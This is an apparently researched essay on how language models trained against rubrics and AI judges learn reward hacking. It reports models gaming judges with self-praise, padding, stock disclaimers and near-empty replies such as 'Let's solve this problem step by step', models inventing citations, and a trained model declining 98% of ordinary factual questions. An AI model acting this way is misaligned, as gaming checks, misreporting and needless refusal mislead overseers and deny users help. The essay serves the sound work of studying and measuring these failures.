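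Even when training really improves what a rubric measures, it can worsen something the rubric leaves out. Manheim points out that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's measured results, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Similarly, training that perfects a memo's citations could make its analysis of the local economy thinner. Readers also have to stop treating a pass as a sign of general care, as they stopped doing with correct spelling. Someone who still trusts a memo's forecast because its references are in order is worse off than before, however good the references are.

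The reply does count against a blanket rule that developers should never train on a useful check. Neel Nanda disputes one version of that rule in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, arguing that training on readings of a model's internal workings could plausibly help safety and that it would be a mistake not to find out. For criteria such as "presents the strongest opposing view", the reply holds only if training produces better objections, not just more paragraphs that resemble them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* predicts that a strongly optimised model will satisfy the reward instead of the real goal when the reward is learnable and easier to satisfy, and a paragraph about paperwork is much easier to produce than a strong objection.

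## The case that it depends on what faking costs

Bob's poster failed because anyone can get one translated sentence without speaking French. If he had asked for half an hour of French conversation in a room without phones, nearly all of his winners would have spoken French, however widely he advertised the prize. Economists and computer scientists who study scoring rules have built models of this, in which people raise their scores in whatever way is easiest for them. A criterion therefore remains reliable as a target when doing the work is the easiest way to meet it.

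### Paying for the measurable part of a job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, both effects can occur, because pay for results motivates effort and also directs it towards the work that is rewarded.

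Suppose that a test measures basic skills without error, that nobody can measure higher-order thinking, and that teachers would teach some of it anyway. The best bonus per unit of measured skill is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises, and their ratio is the amount of effort the teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit put into basic skills. If both kinds of effort are worth 10 and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking, the best bonus is 5. If each extra hour takes a full hour from thinking, the best bonus is zero. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be above 10.

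In another of their cases, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works, and a job done without care is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, provided the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for that fee.

The weights in the memo's rubric work like these bonuses. A judge can easily see whether a reference follows each claim, but can hardly measure how good the memo's analysis of the local labour market is. Under the formula, the weight on references should be low if they compete with the analysis for space in a short memo, and higher if finding them also improves the analysis. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same theory to AI systems, where it says the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent.

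Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another. For the memo, a developer could train one model intensively to find and quote evidence, and have a second model, never trained on citation scores, write the recommendation. The second model would still have to learn good judgment from something other than those scores.

### When the same work passes several criteria

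Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask whether any scoring rule can get people to do the work an evaluator wants. In their example, a teacher marks a test and some homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet. Suppose a unit of effort adds 2 points to each mark if spent studying, or 3 points to one mark if spent cheating or copying. If only the test counts, the student does best by cheating. If the two marks are added with equal weight, studying earns 4 points and cheating or copying earns 3, so the student studies.

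Their general test is how much effort it would take to match the marks from a unit of studying by other means. Here the student would need 2/3 of a unit of cheating and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in total, so studying takes less effort. If cheating and copying each added 5 points, the total would be 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no rule that rewards higher marks could then persuade the student to study. They also prove that whenever the total is at least 1, some weighted sum of the marks can. Additive scoring is therefore not the obstacle in their model. Conjunctive scoring has the same limit, because a student who can match every mark with less effort than studying takes can match any combination of them.

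The memo's criteria can work in the same way. Suppose an hour spent reading evaluations of earlier retraining programmes adds 2 points to every criterion that the reading helps with, such as the sources, the assumptions and the opposing view, while an hour of faking adds 5 points to only one of them. If the criteria have equal weight:

| Criteria that reading helps with | Points from an hour of reading | Points from an hour of faking | Hours of faking needed to match an hour of reading |
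|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |

Adding a third criterion makes reading worthwhile, even though faking is still a faster way to pass any single criterion. But if an hour of faking earned 20 points, reading would have to help with ten criteria. More criteria also wouldn't help if one trick worked on all of them. For example, a confident style that added 3 points to every criterion would beat reading under any weights. Such a trick could also work on human judges if their general impression of a memo influences every score, as may have happened with the consulting experts.

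The student in this model knows exactly how effort turns into marks, but an AI system in training never reads the rubric. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who only partly understand the rule. Still, keeping a rubric secret is unlikely to protect it for long. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that the decisions a rule produces reveal information about it, and a training run supplies thousands of scores.

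### Whether a criterion causes quality

The teacher in the classroom example knows that studying produces learning. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) considers an employer who doesn't know whether the behaviour it rewards produces skill. A software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes them better engineers, they have improved. If it is only a sign of skill they already had, they have gamed the rule, because their scores rose and their skill didn't. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

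Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could reliably design rules that produce improvement could also work out what causes what. Suppose two things are correlated, and people can change only the first. A rule can make people improve the second if and only if the first causes it. Designing good incentives therefore requires causal knowledge, which past records alone generally can't supply.

A criterion can lead people to improve even if it isn't itself a cause of quality. In one of their examples, the score depends only on a symptom of quality, but people still improve because changing the symptom together with its cause is easier than changing the symptom alone. References in a memo could work this way. Adding a reference doesn't make an employment forecast more accurate, but if the easiest way to produce a reference that passes a check is to find and read the study, rewarding references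 will lead to reading.

In an archive of civil servants' memos, those that list their assumptions might be better argued, but that wouldn't show whether writing the list improved the argument. A government could find out by asking a random half of its analysts to list their assumptions before they write, then having experts compare the memos without knowing which analysts had been asked. The result would apply to those analysts, but a language model might write its list only after settling on a recommendation, so developers would need to run a similar trial on the model itself.

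### Inspecting the citations

An evaluator can also make faking more expensive by inspecting some of the work. Suppose a citation earns 1 point. Reading the source costs the author the equivalent of 0.5 points, and inventing a use of it costs 0.05. An inspector checks each citation with probability p, and an author caught faking earns nothing and pays a fine F. The expected payoffs are

honest citation: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

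invented citation: (1 − p) × 1 − pF − 0.05 = 0.95 − p(1 + F)

Honesty is the better strategy when p(1 + F) is greater than 0.45, where p is the share of citations the inspector checks and F is the fine. The inspector has to check more than 45% of citations if there is no fine, but just over 15% is enough if the fine is 2.

In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) prove more generally that faking stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by what a caught faker loses, is at least as large as the saving from faking. In their example, an applicant can qualify by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or by misreporting assets, which costs 0.2 and a further 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is 5%, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the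 same applicant, under the same scoring rule, earns the credential. The memo's rubric can therefore keep its criterion on sources, even though references are easy to invent, provided that somebody opens enough of them.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If they catch 80% of the fakes they check but wrongly flag 10% of honest citations, the condition becomes p × (0.8 − 0.1) × (1 + F) > 0.45, and with a fine of 2 they have to check more than 21% of citations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that, because some honest people will be punished, the best level of inspection is the lowest that deters faking. They also find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few inspections, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more inspections.

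### What a model has instead of effort

These calculations don't apply directly to a language model, which spends no effort in the human sense. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of deterrence to AI training, but it uses "incentivized" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. Unless the developer penalizes the model for computing time, nothing in training corresponds to the 0.5 for reading a source or the 0.05 for inventing one.

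Training can reinforce only what the model writes, so how rarely the model already produces a behaviour takes the place of its cost. Suppose that before training, 30% of a model's memos invent uses of sources and 1% make genuine use of them. In a group of eight memos, 2.4 on average will contain invented uses, but only about one group in thirteen will include any genuine use. Even a judge that prefers genuine use will seldom have the chance to reward it.

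Many developers also penalise a model for drifting from its starting behaviour. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the language model as an economic agent whose response is limited in a similar way, by a mathematical term called entropy regularisation. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best response multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(expected reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If effort costs nothing, genuine citations will outnumber invented ones after training when

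p(1 + F) > β × ln(f / g)

where f and g are the shares of invented and genuine uses before training. For 30% and 1%, the logarithm is about 3.4. If β is 0.1, the inspector has to check more than 34% of citations with no fine, or about 11% with a fine of 2. Had the two behaviours been equally common at the start, any inspection at all would have been enough. But the formula gives the best possible response, and a training run that rarely samples genuine use may stop well short of it.

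Rubric scores also limit the fine, since a score between 0 and 1 can't fall below 0. In the memo's rubric, the criterion on sources is worth 0.2. If an inspector catches a fake, the developer could cancel the whole score, and the memo would lose that 0.2 and up to 0.8 from other criteria. The fine is therefore at most four times what the citations earned. With the effort levels in the example, the inspection rate would have to exceed 9% to deter faking, and the developer couldn't lower that rate by raising the fine.

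Developers can fine a model by allowing negative rewards, but a large fine doesn't necessarily make up for rare audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models on scores from a weak reward model. In a random share of cases, they replaced that score with one from a stronger reward and fined the answer if the weak model had overrated it by more than a set margin. They kept the audit probability multiplied by the fine rate at 1, which Gary Becker's theory of deterrence predicts should deter equally well however rare the audits are. With no audits, judges preferred the trained model's answers to those from before this training 66.6% of the time. Auditing 2% of answers with a fine rate of 50 raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a rate of 5 raised it to 71.4%.

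Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the way training works. A person can weigh a 2% risk of ruin before acting, but in a training run the few penalized answers produce extreme corrections that dominate the update. The rare, severe audits did reduce gaming, halving the share of the apparent gains that the stronger reward didn't support, but they barely improved the answers.

Training an AI auditor as well creates a further problem. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor earns reward for catching bad answers and loses some for each audit, so it has less reason to check as the other model becomes more honest. At the point where neither gains by changing, the inspection rate is the temptation to fake divided by what a caught faker loses. With the citation numbers and a fine of 2, that is 0.45/3, or 15%. The share of honest answers depends only on what the auditor gains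 and loses, so a larger fine leads to fewer inspections and no more honesty. This balance isn't stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust both models' rewards during training. In a programming experiment, this reduced false answers by as much as 52% compared with their best alternatives. A developer can avoid the auditor's side of the problem by keeping the inspection rate constant.

The citation example also leaves out the option of citing nothing. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the answering model without an auditor, it learned to decline almost every question. Wang and colleagues found something similar with a reward model that couldn't check facts but favoured answers that looked diligent. When they asked one of their models about nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things, it invented details about 95% of them before training and 30% afterwards. But after training it also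 left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead, and its share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

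## What happened when models were trained on rubrics

Incentive theory can predict when faking is rewarded, but only training runs show how often models end up doing it. Researchers first measured the effect with reward models trained on people's preferences, which developers used before rubrics became common. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human raters because they could not afford enough human ratings. They trained smaller reward models to copy its choices, optimised a language model against the small ones, and tracked the scores the large model gave its outputs. Those scores rose at first and then fell, even as the small models' scores kept rising.

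One of their two methods, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method they found that

R = d × (α − βd)

Here R is the large model's score relative to the start, d measures how far the language model's behaviour has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the small reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1 when d is 2 and returns to 0 when d is 4. The researchers chose the formula using searches through up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results of searches through 60,000.

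If the small models' errors had been simple random noise, R would have risen more slowly than expected but never fallen. The fall suggests that the errors grew as the search reached unusual answers, or that the models had some other weakness the search could exploit. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. The size of the language model made little difference, as versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overshot by almost the same amount.

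Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar gap when people were the judges. After training on human approval, their models became better at convincing evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer, but no better at answering questions or writing programs correctly.

### Four training runs and a stronger panel

Rubrics should be harder to exploit than a single learned score because each criterion is specific. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published the most detailed test of this so far. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on medical prompts and twice on scientific ones. For each subject, one run used rewards from a weak judge and the other used rewards from a strong judge, with all other training settings the same.

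The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers the model wrote before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were undeserved passes, which training can reinforce.

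### Credits that the panel rejects

To separate real improvement from exploited mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the model every 25 training steps on 300 test prompts. They looked only at newly earned credits, meaning criteria that the training judge had failed at the previous check and now passed. The exploitation rate is the share of these credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

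exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the retraining memo newly passes the criteria on sources, assumptions and the opposing view, each with a weight of 2. If all three panel members reject the opposing-view pass, the rate is 2/6, or 33%. If only two reject it, the rate is zero. The measure therefore leaves out cases that divide the panel and probably understates how many credits are undeserved.

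| | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The rise in the hacking rate under the weak judge matters more than the level of the rate, because a judge can score two similar answers differently and so move a criterion from fail to pass even if the model has learned nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the strong judge reduced hacking without eliminating it, but the flat rate under that judge could also be ordinary judging error. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares a training judge with a stronger one. It looks for a gap between their scores that widens during training, because a fixed bias in either judge could change the size of the gap but wouldn't make it grow.

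Even a rising rate could have an innocent cause, since the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But other measurements suggest a real problem in the medical run with the weak judge. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38, then fell to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept rising. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

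Training with the weak judge therefore improved the model at first and then made it worse, though the model still ended well above where it started. The judge's own scores didn't show when the improvement stopped. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

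### How judges give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits that the training judges had given. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and Mahmoud and colleagues grouped the explanations into three categories of similar size.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a compound requirement. For example, a criterion might ask the memo to state its main assumptions and explain how the advice would change if each were wrong, and the judge would pass a memo that only listed the assumptions. The judges already had instructions to fail an answer that missed any part of a criterion, with an exception for lists of examples.

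In another 34.6%, the judge credited content that the answer never stated. The memo's rubric might require a warning that the employment forecast depends on local care homes continuing to hire. If the memo recommends courses for carers without this warning, a judge may infer it from the recommendation and pass the memo. A civil servant who wrote that recommendation may well have had the condition in mind, but the minister reading the memo still wouldn't see the warning.

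The remaining 29.4% were errors of precision, in which the judge matched the topic or a related idea instead of the claim. Suppose the criterion requires the objection that many participants would have found work without the programme, but the memo says that critics doubt the courses will lead to jobs. Both objections are about employment, but only the required one challenges the idea that the programme deserves credit for everyone who finds work.

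The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Apparently the model could earn more credit without inventing new tricks, by writing more answers of the kind that judges already misread. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect a basic limit of checking answers against rubrics. That conclusion may be too broad, because both judges are OpenAI models and worked from identical instructions.

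### Judges with known weaknesses

Nobody knew beforehand which mistakes GPT-4o-mini would make, so it is hard to say why training found some of them sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant the weakness themselves. (They are a different team from the one behind *Rent-Seeking Language Models*.) One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and another looks only for a planted feature:

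training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 if it didn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise, which in the memo might be a sentence calling the analysis rigorous and comprehensive. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each feature on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to produce the feature, and the training score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell.

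The time this took varied widely. Wang and colleagues compared it with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. The ratio is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones, and below 1 if it was less common.

| Planted feature | Task | Early odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
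| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompanied good answers tended to spread first, probably because training reinforced them along with whatever made those answers good. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds, it is a problem for reasoning audits. The signs that auditors look for, such as stated assumptions, already accompany careful work in the writing that models learn from, so training could inflate them first.

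How hard a feature was to produce also mattered. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The format also spread much more slowly once hacking had begun. Wang and colleagues suspect that two combinations showed no hacking because the feature was too rare in the model's answers to be discovered in time during training.

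Some models scored worse after training than before. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted feature, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The other two medical runs that showed hacking scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they improved on the starting model but missed most of the gain from training without a planted feature. On a general chatbot benchmark, some of the affected models declined very little. Wang and colleagues think the AI judge used there may also reward the planted features.

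CHERRL can't show how common such weaknesses are in ordinary judges. Its bonus of 0.5 is also large, although varying it from 0.3 to 1.0 didn't change which kinds of feature took longest to emerge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that nobody planted. While a model was being trained on questions with known answers, its responses shrank to openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed these responses even though it had been given the correct answers.

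The researchers then gave several judges ten empty responses of this kind, including a single colon and a blank space, for questions from five datasets. On average, LLaMA3-70B passed 81% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and GPT-o1 6%. A much smaller Qwen model passed only 13%, so larger models weren't necessarily harder to fool. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't reliably help. On school arithmetic, it raised the smaller model's rate from 13% to 88%.

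On ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, so a developer who tested it only on those would have thought it a good judge. But training moves a model towards whatever the judge passes, including responses that no person would submit. After Zhao and colleagues retrained a judge with 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, the average rate at which it passed the ten test responses fell to 0.1%, even though none of the ten was among those sentences. These judges are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a judge grading the retraining memo would have no correct answer to compare it with.

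### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A better judge can't help with faults that the rubric doesn't mention. To test for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge with those of the starting model on 500 prompts. When the three panel members used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%.

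The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges worked from instructions that listed the first five qualities and required them to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Someone who wanted a long checklist of possibilities might disagree with their overall ratings. But all three judges rated the trained answers worse overall and lower on correctness, and a doctor or a minister would presumably care about both.

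Overall quality fell less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell 0.95 points, compared with 2.26 with the weak judge, though the two were measured slightly differently. In science it fell 0.31 points instead of 1.65. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

The most likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria by type. Presence criteria, which reward including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, over half of it for stating a specific fact. Absence criteria, such as containing no incorrect medical statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria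 for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence telling the reader to see a doctor can meet many of these criteria.

The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was about the same. This suggests that errors increased because the model made more claims, not because each claim was less reliable. A reader of the longer answer still has more errors to find. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested whether quality recovers when weight is shifted towards absence criteria.

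Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. Judgments with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5% of those prompts, compared with 27.8% in the original test, and overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. They see this as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. Balance could explain the closer agreement but not the smaller fall in quality, because the judges who measured quality never saw the HealthBench criteria and the model hadn't trained on them.

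The retraining memo's rubric has the same bias, but more strongly, because it has no absence criteria at all. A model trained on it could add so many genuine sources, assumptions, percentages and objections that a minister could no longer find the three facts on which the decision depends. Every verdict would be correct, so neither a better judge nor a check for invented references would detect the problem.

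### A stopping signal from the model itself

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when training has stopped helping. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, needs no judge. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt. Then they calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

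gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers with the rubric in view. As the gap approaches zero, the model's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it. Suppose the gap for memos shrinks from −0.30 to −0.10 during training and then widens to −0.14. The widening suggests that the model has begun to move away from what the criteria ask for, even if the judge's scores are still rising.

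In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judges, the gap stalled or reversed midway through training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap peaked would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training score peaked. The difference is small because the panel's score had fallen only slightly by the end of training.

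In the same test, the starting model could already meet most medical criteria when told what they were. With the rubric in its instructions, it scored 0.75 with the panel, compared with a best score of 0.38 without the rubric after training with the weak judge. Training seems to have taught the model which criteria to expect more than it taught new medical skills.

The signal measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is any good. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have had no reason to stop. But in medicine, the panel liked the resulting model's answers less than the original ones when it judged without the rubric.

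### How far the results reach

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the computing required, so it's unknown how much the results would vary between runs. The largest model they trained has 32 billion parameters, and the CHERRL results come mainly from one with 4 billion. Exploitation didn't decrease with model size in the medical runs, but those runs are weak evidence about the far larger systems that governments and companies are likely to consult.

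The reference scores also come from a panel of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test the panel was no better. The strong judge's apparent near-perfect record may therefore partly reflect mistakes it shares with the panel.

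GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, about four to six points lower than the panel. This small gap in accuracy on ordinary answers came with a large difference in how much training exploited the judge. The expert comparison used other prompts and other models' answers, but, like the empty responses that fooled Qwen2.5-72B, it suggests that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicts how it will perform as a source of reward.

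Most criteria in the medical rubrics were about facts that someone could look up. A judge deciding whether a memo presents the strongest opposing view has less to check its decision against, so its error rate may well be higher, though none of these experiments measured that.

### What each position gains and loses

Some of the results support Ought's side. Rubric training with a strong judge raised the HealthBench score by about half, and even training with the weak judge made the model better at medical questions. But these judges read finished answers, so the gains don't show that supervising reasoning step by step would work for advice. The fall in correctness is also evidence against the hope that a system rewarded for good process would have nothing to game.

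The critics were right about weak judges. By the end of the medical run judged by GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected about two in three of the new credits, so a new pass was more likely to be wrong than right. But the runs with the strong judge contradict the critics' general claim that a rewarded criterion stops being evidence. In those runs, more than 70% of the new credits were accepted by at least one panel member. A pass is still some evidence that the answer meets the criterion, but a high total score became a poor guide to whether the answer was good.

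The view that everything depends on how hard the criteria are to fake explains the difference between the judges, and the slow spread of the fixed format in CHERRL also supports it. It explains less well why the medical model trained with the strong judge gave worse answers, even though it met many more criteria without faking them. That model is more like Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who drops creative thinking to concentrate on the test, than Kleinberg and Raghavan's student, who cheats. Making the memo's criteria harder to fake would therefore not fix this problem unless the rubric also penalised false statistics and padding.

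## Citations, stated assumptions and hedges after training

People who audit advice usually ask for its sources, its assumptions and an honest account of its uncertainty. Training can produce the outward signs of these, as it did with safety disclaimers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, but there is little direct evidence about how informative citations, stated assumptions and hedges are once a model has trained on a reasoning audit. Most studies examine models that have had only ordinary training, so their results show how informative each sign is before an audit adds pressure.

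### How a citation can fail

A citation in the retraining memo can fail in three ways, and each needs a different check.

| Failure | What it would look like in the memo | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The memo cites a 2019 evaluation that nobody wrote | Search for the document |
| Unsupportive source | The evaluation exists, but it found no effect on employment | Read the document |
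| Unused source | The evaluation supports the claim, but the model wrote the claim first and then attached the nearest match | Run experiments on the model |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer depended on the cited source. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers from documents that a search has found.) The paper's example is a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model can cite a document that says so, and the citation is correct even though the document had no influence on the answer. It can also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears there.

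A reference can also be partly wrong, pointing to a real paper but giving the wrong authors, title or year. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats these errors separately from completely invented references. It cites Sakai and colleagues, who found nearly 300 published papers with at least one hallucinated citation. Most of the papers were from 2025, and the reviewers apparently hadn't looked up every reference.

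### Invented sources

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether models invent sources because training favours answers that look well supported. The paper is a single-author preprint, but Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real works that few others had cited, and 100 concerned works that didn't exist. Twelve checkpoints answered all of them. These were saved versions of three open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and to favour answers that evaluators prefer. For two of the three models, the last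 stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

Software looked up every reference in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web access reviewed those the software couldn't confirm. On questions about little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. This is partly because base models rarely cite anything. The base version of OLMo-2 gave a citation in 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the final version.

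A second experiment changed only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two supporting citations, the share of post-trained models' answers that contained an invented citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. For base models, the share fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing altogether. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of post-trained models' answers contained an invented citation, so length explains only part of the rise.

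Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, and the difference shrank to 41.5 points, mainly because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B went from a rate of 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The effect on post-trained models therefore looks solid, but base models vary in their response.

Some of the effect also arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to include an invented one. If each citation independently had a 30% chance of being invented, 30% of answers with one citation would contain an invention, compared with 66% of answers with three. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the effect of the prompt became much smaller but didn't disappear.

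To test whether a careless evaluator would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that saw only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the authors' names looked plausible. It was never told whether the sources existed. Given one answer from a base model and one from its post-trained version, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and nearly all of those comparisons were ties. The preference model was responding to the number of citations, which the memo's rubric would also reward if its judge only checked that a reference followed each claim. The experiment doesn't show that the rewards used to train these checkpoints worked this way.

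One of Naboulsi's main predictions failed. If inventing sources were a strategy for earning reward, post-training should have raised it most on questions about little-cited works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. The rise was no steeper there, and the three extra checkpoints showed a slight opposite pattern. Most of the increase had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples and receives no reward. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply sources on request whether or not they know any. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven".

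Either explanation gives the memo's reader reason to doubt its citations, because a criterion that demands a source for every claim is also a request for citations. The developer needs to know which explanation is right. If rewards cause the inventions, the developer has to change the rewards, but if obedience causes them, letting the model leave gaps might be enough. When a prompt told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%, although this doesn't show that the remaining citations were more reliable. Giving the model a search tool may help less than expected. Naboulsi cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research tools with access to a database of cases still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

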